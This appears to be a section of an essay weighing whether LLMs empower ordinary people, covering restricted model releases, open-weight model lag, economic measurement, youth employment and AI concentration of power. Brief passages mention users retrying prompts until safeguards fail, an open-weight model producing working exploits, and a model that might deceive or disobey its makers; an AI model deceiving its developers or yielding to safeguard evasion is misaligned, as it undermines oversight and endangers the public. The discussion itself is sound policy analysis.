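One way to check whether money or position limits access is to ask whether a customer could get a better model by paying more. In April 2026, customers could not get Claude Mythos Preview this way. Anthropic cited the model's hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The public therefore waited about two months for a model of this class, and still could not use it for everything, because Fable 5's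 safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

Gavriel Cohen, who runs a company that builds AI agents, objects to this arrangement. In *Don't go quietly into the AI night*, Cohen (2026) describes a "technical clergy" that builds the best systems, gets privileged access to them and decides which capabilities everyone else may use. His business depends on access to other companies' models, so he has a stake in this, but his description fits the Mythos release well. Anthropic also had a serious reason for the arrangement, since a model that finds security holes for defenders can find them for attackers too.

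The wait for public release could become longer. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

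Mills' sources are anonymous, and people who fear a technology may overstate how powerful it is. But there is public evidence of an internal-external gap, the difference between the models a company's staff use and the best it offers the public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. We can't tell from such results how long the gap lasts, since a company might release the same model a month later. If companies keep training models while they slow their releases, the gap will grow, even if Bill Gates and a student can still buy the same chatbot.

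### How quickly everyone else catches up

Karpathy has said little about who controls the models. In December 2025, in swyx's thread *LLM Year in Review* on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a reader asked how 2025 had changed the concentration of power in the industry, and what was happening with open-source models and models that run on people's own machines. The reader also objected to Karpathy's description of Claude Code as running on the user's computer, because the model itself runs in the cloud. Karpathy answered only the objection. He wrote that he had meant the user's data and settings, "not compute and where it happens to run today", and later edited his review to make that clearer.

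Open-weight models are the best evidence on the rest of the question. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run one, and the developer cannot take back a downloaded copy. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes the scores of the leading open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached them. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, collects the group's similar comparisons. *How far behind are open models* (2026), by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

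| Source | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
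| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |

A three-month lag is short enough to be good evidence against the idea that only rich organisations can get strong AI. The true lag may be longer, though, because developers of open models can train on questions that resemble a public test. That would explain why the lag is nearly twice as long on private tests. It could also be shorter, because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly. The WeirdML team found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, shortly before Karpathy wrote his essay, and had grown since.

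The gap with the leading models also changes quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that when the model appeared in October, it scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points below the leading Claude Opus 5.5, at half the price. Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). The gap grew because newer closed models had come out, a pattern the newsletter Interconnects calls "perpetual catch-up". Raschka points out that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the lag behind the 5,000 insiders longer than any figure in the table.

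Part of the lag in cybersecurity is deliberate. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing its weights. Even an open-weight developer limited which capabilities the public received.

There is disagreement about how much of the catching up distillation explains. American AI companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models this way, and three US security agencies have acted against the practice. Moonshot credits its own design work for the progress of Kimi K3. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that the later Kimi K3.1 Pro supports Moonshot's claim, because it improved after the Americans had strengthened their defences. Maier's account weakens this argument, because it describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with more reinforcement learning. The later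 model would therefore have inherited anything that Kimi K3 had gained from distillation.

Few individuals could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. It has around three trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, they would fill nearly fifty 32-gigabyte graphics cards. Most people will use such a model through a company that hosts it, but several companies can host the same model and compete on price. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

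Parallel attempts can help people with small budgets too. Suppose a cheap open-weight model solves 60% of programming tasks and an expensive closed one solves 80%, at ten times the price per attempt. If two attempts by the cheap model were independent and a test could identify a correct solution, they would succeed 84% of the time (1 − 0.4^2), at a fifth of the price of one attempt by the expensive model. In practice the real figure would be lower, because the second attempt would often fail on the same hard tasks, but a good test can still help a cheap model narrow the gap.

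A lag of a few months matters when the user has an opponent. The furniture restorer loses nothing if the model that analyses her invoices is six months old, but a company defending its network against someone with a newer model might lose a great deal. Even older capabilities are dangerous in that kind of contest. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

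## How to use the claim in economic and political forecasts

Karpathy described who had gained from LLMs by April 2025. Using his claim to forecast growth, jobs or political power requires a further premise for each, and some of those premises are less well supported than the claim.

### Gains that GDP leaves out

Suppose a family stops paying a tutor $50 a week because their daughter can work through her algebra with the free version of ChatGPT. GDP counts what people pay for, so measured consumption falls by $50 a week until the family spends the money on something else. If they never had a tutor, her progress adds nothing to GDP. An economist who looked only at GDP would miss her gain in both cases.

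Forecasters who use Karpathy's claim to predict faster measured growth have to assume that people will sell what they make with LLMs or spend the time they save on more paid work. Those who predict that life will improve while output stays flat have to assume instead that the gains that GDP misses are large. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated a consumer surplus of $97 billion for 2024, about a third of one percent of American GDP. If a growth forecast turned out two percentage points too high, the missed gains would have to be six times that size to explain the error. A surplus that stays at $97 billion every year also raises living standards only once, so it cannot explain a growth shortfall that continues for years.

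Hidden gains are also a convenient excuse, because no one can refute them with output figures. Anyone who predicts them should say in advance where they would show up, such as in a repeat of the same survey.

### How long organisations take

If organisations are the bottleneck, AI's effect on the whole economy should trail well behind what the models can do. This forecast assumes that most of the economic gain has to come through organisations and that they will stay slow to adopt AI.

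The fullest argument that institutions will stay slow is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published eight days after Karpathy's essay. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate several stages of technological change. Invention produces new methods, such as LLMs, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and firms, laws and habits adapt. Each stage can move only so fast, and the economic effect comes only at the end, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformation to take decades. They call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

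Their historical model is the electrification of factories. Factory owners gained little when they replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the floor around the work and retrained the staff.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimated that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that AI makes an assisted hour 25% more productive. At that rate, people would have to use AI in a fifth of all working hours to raise productivity by 5%.

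The reply is that LLMs avoid much of what slowed the adoption of electricity. A new model can reach every customer over the internet on the day of its release, and nobody has to rebuild a factory first. Agents can work with a company's existing software and do some of the adapting themselves, such as connecting or rewriting old systems. New companies can organise themselves around agents from the start and take customers from older ones.

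In his slides, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation, as happened with self-driving cars. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies the assumptions behind slow timelines and explores what would follow if human-level AI couldn't be developed "in an Ivory Tower". Developers have made a great deal of progress in the lab on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody has a comparable test for running a hospital ward.

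A survey of French firms suggests that access to generative AI is no longer the main difficulty. Genre and Parpais (2026) reported on the Banque de France survey, which covered firms with at least 20 employees and ran from February to April 2026. It found that 67% of firms used generative AI, but only 31% of those using it had already seen productivity gains, and 38% of firms named a lack of use cases as the main obstacle to using it more.

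In the same survey, about 83% of firms with 1,000 or more employees used generative AI, compared with 64% of those with 20 to 49. This fits poorly with Karpathy's argument that inertia slows large organisations. Part of the difference may again come from counting firms rather than workers.

It therefore makes more sense to assume a short delay for software companies and a long one for hospitals and courts than to assume a single delay for the whole economy.

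### Who gains at work

An employee who learns at home to draft reports twice as fast might get a raise, be given more tasks or be laid off. Widespread personal use of language models is not enough to predict which. A forecast that workers will gain has to assume that employers will still want as many of them, and the best evidence on this is about young workers.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI, mainly using GPT-4's ratings of how much an LLM could help with each task. To separate jobs where AI replaces human work from jobs where it assists, they used Anthropic's data on what people ask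 Claude to do.

The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). A year earlier, the same shortfall was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

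Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying them off. The declines in young people's employment were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, and were largest in occupations that rely on knowledge people can learn from a textbook.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet say whether AI is causing the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample is also a poor test of Karpathy's claim because it covers full-time employees and includes few firms with fewer than ten staff. A 24-year-old who used an LLM to start a business alone would count only as someone whom no firm hired.

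France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compared occupations by how easily generative AI could perform or assist their tasks. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI could do so more easily. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. However, fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

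Those findings are compatible. If a firm of a hundred people loses ten a year and replaces them all, it stays at a hundred. If only six leave and are replaced, it still has a hundred staff but has hired four fewer newcomers. This also suggests a rival explanation, in which people who are nervous about the economy stay in their jobs and so fewer posts open up.

Canadian evidence gives that kind of explanation more weight. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that existing studies could not determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms had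 adopted too little AI.

If AI does explain some of the gap, the result fits Karpathy's argument from breadth better than his conclusion. In the earlier example, an LLM raised a furniture restorer from 2 to 6 out of ten at drafting a contract. A recent law graduate who hoped to be paid for drafting may also score about 6. Both are "regular people", but the restorer gains and the graduate loses because adequate drafting is now nearly free.

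Dash (2025) argues that investors concentrated on AI coding tools because they wanted to make programmers less powerful and cut their pay. Karpathy's explanation, that coding is easy to check and in high demand from businesses, doesn't require such a motive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the change had so far appeared in employment rather than in base pay.

### From wide use to political power

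To predict that wide use of AI will give individuals political power, a forecaster must assume that many people with cheap AI can resist a few with expensive AI.

George Orwell argued that tanks favour despotism because they are complex, expensive and hard to make, while muskets and rifles are "inherently democratic". Stanley (2025) applied this distinction to LLMs in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. ChatGPT looked to him like a tank in 2022, but by August 2025 he was less sure, because more companies could build models, open models were catching up, and smaller ones did useful work on local machines. He proposed to watch whether training remained big science, whether people could run the models they wanted on their own hardware, and whether open-source research stayed healthy.

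By those tests, the results in December 2026 are mixed. The best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed ones, but it was too large to run at home. Most people get access to powerful models through companies that can withdraw it. Stanley's worst case is a handful of companies that filter what people learn, watch what they ask and refuse service to anyone they choose, as payment card companies already refuse some businesses.

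Muskets also worked politically because a thousand farmers who had them made an army. People who ask a chatbot about their own tax returns would still have to organise to become a movement.

The personal computer is the hopeful precedent, but Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) explains why AI may not follow it. In the 1960s many people on the left hated computers as large machines that served companies and the military. Californian hobbyists thought small, cheap ones could free people instead, and their movement led to the Apple II. AI has been moving the other way, because developers get more intelligence by adding computing power, data and electricity, which requires ever larger data centres. The few organisations that can afford them might capture all the economic value. The essay's author, who works on AI safety, calls concentration of power a possible "default path" but thinks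 people and legislators can still choose another. That path would have checks and balances, and no one, including the AI, would have a monopoly on intelligence.

This argument holds up well for the frontier but is weaker for any fixed level of ability. Distillation and better chips keep making last year's AI smaller and cheaper, so ordinary people eventually get their equivalent of the Apple II. Whether the delay matters depends on what they need it for.

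In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power without a coup, even if AI were cheap enough for everyone to have an excellent assistant. They argue that states and companies have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI takes over more of those roles, each institution can neglect people with fewer consequences for itself. These losses of influence also reinforce one another, since a company that needs few workers can spend its profits lobbying a government that no longer depends on workers' taxes.

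Pensioners are a counterexample, since they do little paid work but have plenty of influence because they vote. However, they live in countries where people still staff the ministries, the courts and the police, so their influence is weak evidence about a state that could do without staff. Total employment has not fallen, so the payroll data don't show this process under way. A rising share of tax revenue from companies rather than wages would be an earlier sign than any change in user counts.

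The case for optimism is that LLMs could make institutions easier to scrutinize. Institutions have long been able to hide things in large volumes of records, because nobody outside has the time to read ten thousand pages of contracts. Stanley suggests that reporters and citizens could use LLMs to search such records. A small group can do a lot this way, since it needs to find only one corrupt contract among all those a ministry has signed. The group still needs an editor, a judge or an electorate willing to act on what it finds.

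Attackers have the same advantage. A defender has to close every hole in a network because a hacker needs only one, and a successful biological attack by one group could kill people everywhere. Wide access therefore strengthens both citizens who watch the powerful and criminals who threaten everybody, often through the same skills. Restricting the riskiest abilities protects people from those criminals but creates the kind of "technical clergy" that Cohen objects to.

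### Better off and further behind

An example with invented numbers shows how people can become more capable while their share of total capability shrinks. The last column is based on the assumption that each side's chance of winning a contest equals its share of the total.

| Situation | Person | Organisation | Organisation's advantage | Person's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before LLMs | 1 | 100 | 100 times | 1.0% |
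| Both use much the same models | 5 | 120 | 24 times | 4.0% |
| Money buys far better AI | 10 | 1,200 | 120 times | 0.8% |

Between the first two rows, the person becomes five times as capable and the organisation improves by a fifth, so the organisation's advantage shrinks from 100 times to 24. This is the situation Karpathy described in April 2025. The organisation then spends enough to raise its capability to 1,200, while the person's doubles again. The person is better off than ever in absolute terms, but the organisation's advantage is now 120 times, which is larger than before LLMs existed.

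The absolute difference grows at every step, from 99 to 115 to 1,190, so even the middle row counts as progress only where the ratio matters. In an auction, the higher bidder wins regardless of the ratio, so the person loses in all three cases.

If abilities could be added together, 100 people would have matched the organisation at the start, 24 in the middle period and 120 at the end. So small groups would have their best chance while the dynamic range is narrow. But in much of life people have no opponent, so someone learning Italian at level 10 loses nothing because a bank is at 1,200.

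### A rule for the internal-external gap

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed a rule that would limit one part of this gap. It amends a plan from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. He suggested requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

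Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that companies not be allowed to use a model to help build its successor until the model has been publicly deployed for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research.

Patel expects the gap to grow without such a rule. Releasing a model takes work that slows research, and it may provoke the public or the government. A company that reaches superintelligence first would also earn far more than it gets from today's users. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked investor letter. According to the letter, Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

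The strongest objection is that release itself could cause a catastrophe. It builds on the doubts about safe release that Mills reported among employees. Among a billion users, some will keep trying prompts until the safeguards fail, and only one of them has to build a weapon. Patel answers that a company with such weak safeguards has even less justification for letting the model build its successor. He compares doing so to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because it is too dangerous for the park.

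His answer works for a model that might deceive or disobey its makers, but less well for one that does exactly as it is told. An obedient model could be safe for vetted researchers to use but deadly if a terrorist used it. Under the rule, the only options are to release that model despite the danger or not use it in research at all. Patel would accept the delay, but a government that feared a foreign rival might not.

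AdamYedidia likes the proposal but points out that 90 days of public use without incident would not prove much about safety inside the company either, because ordinary users don't ask a model to train the next one. The delay may also be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran Amodei's version through the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, because research continued with the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse.

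The rule would matter to Karpathy's claim mainly because it would limit how far ahead insiders can get in AI research. A company could still keep a model to itself for hacking, trading or mathematics.

### Writing the forecast down

"AI will empower ordinary people" can't be scored. A forecaster can turn it into something testable in four steps.

1. Name the quantity: access, use, benefit or power. For power, pick a contest with a winner, such as eviction cases in which the tenant has no lawyer.
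2. Name the group. "Individuals" covers the restorer, the law graduate, the casual user and the programmer with a $200 subscription, and they may move in opposite directions. If the forecast compares people with firms, say whether it counts firms or the workers in them.
3. Give a date, and the source that will decide the matter. Karpathy's "at least for the moment" had no end date, so nobody can say exactly when he stopped being right.
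4. State the assumption about dynamic range, and make a second forecast for the case where it fails. Outsiders cannot measure the distance to internal models, so use something public, such as the open-weight lag on private tests. For example: if that lag is under six months in December 2028, tenants without lawyers will win a larger share of eviction cases than in 2025, and if it is over a year, they will win a smaller one.
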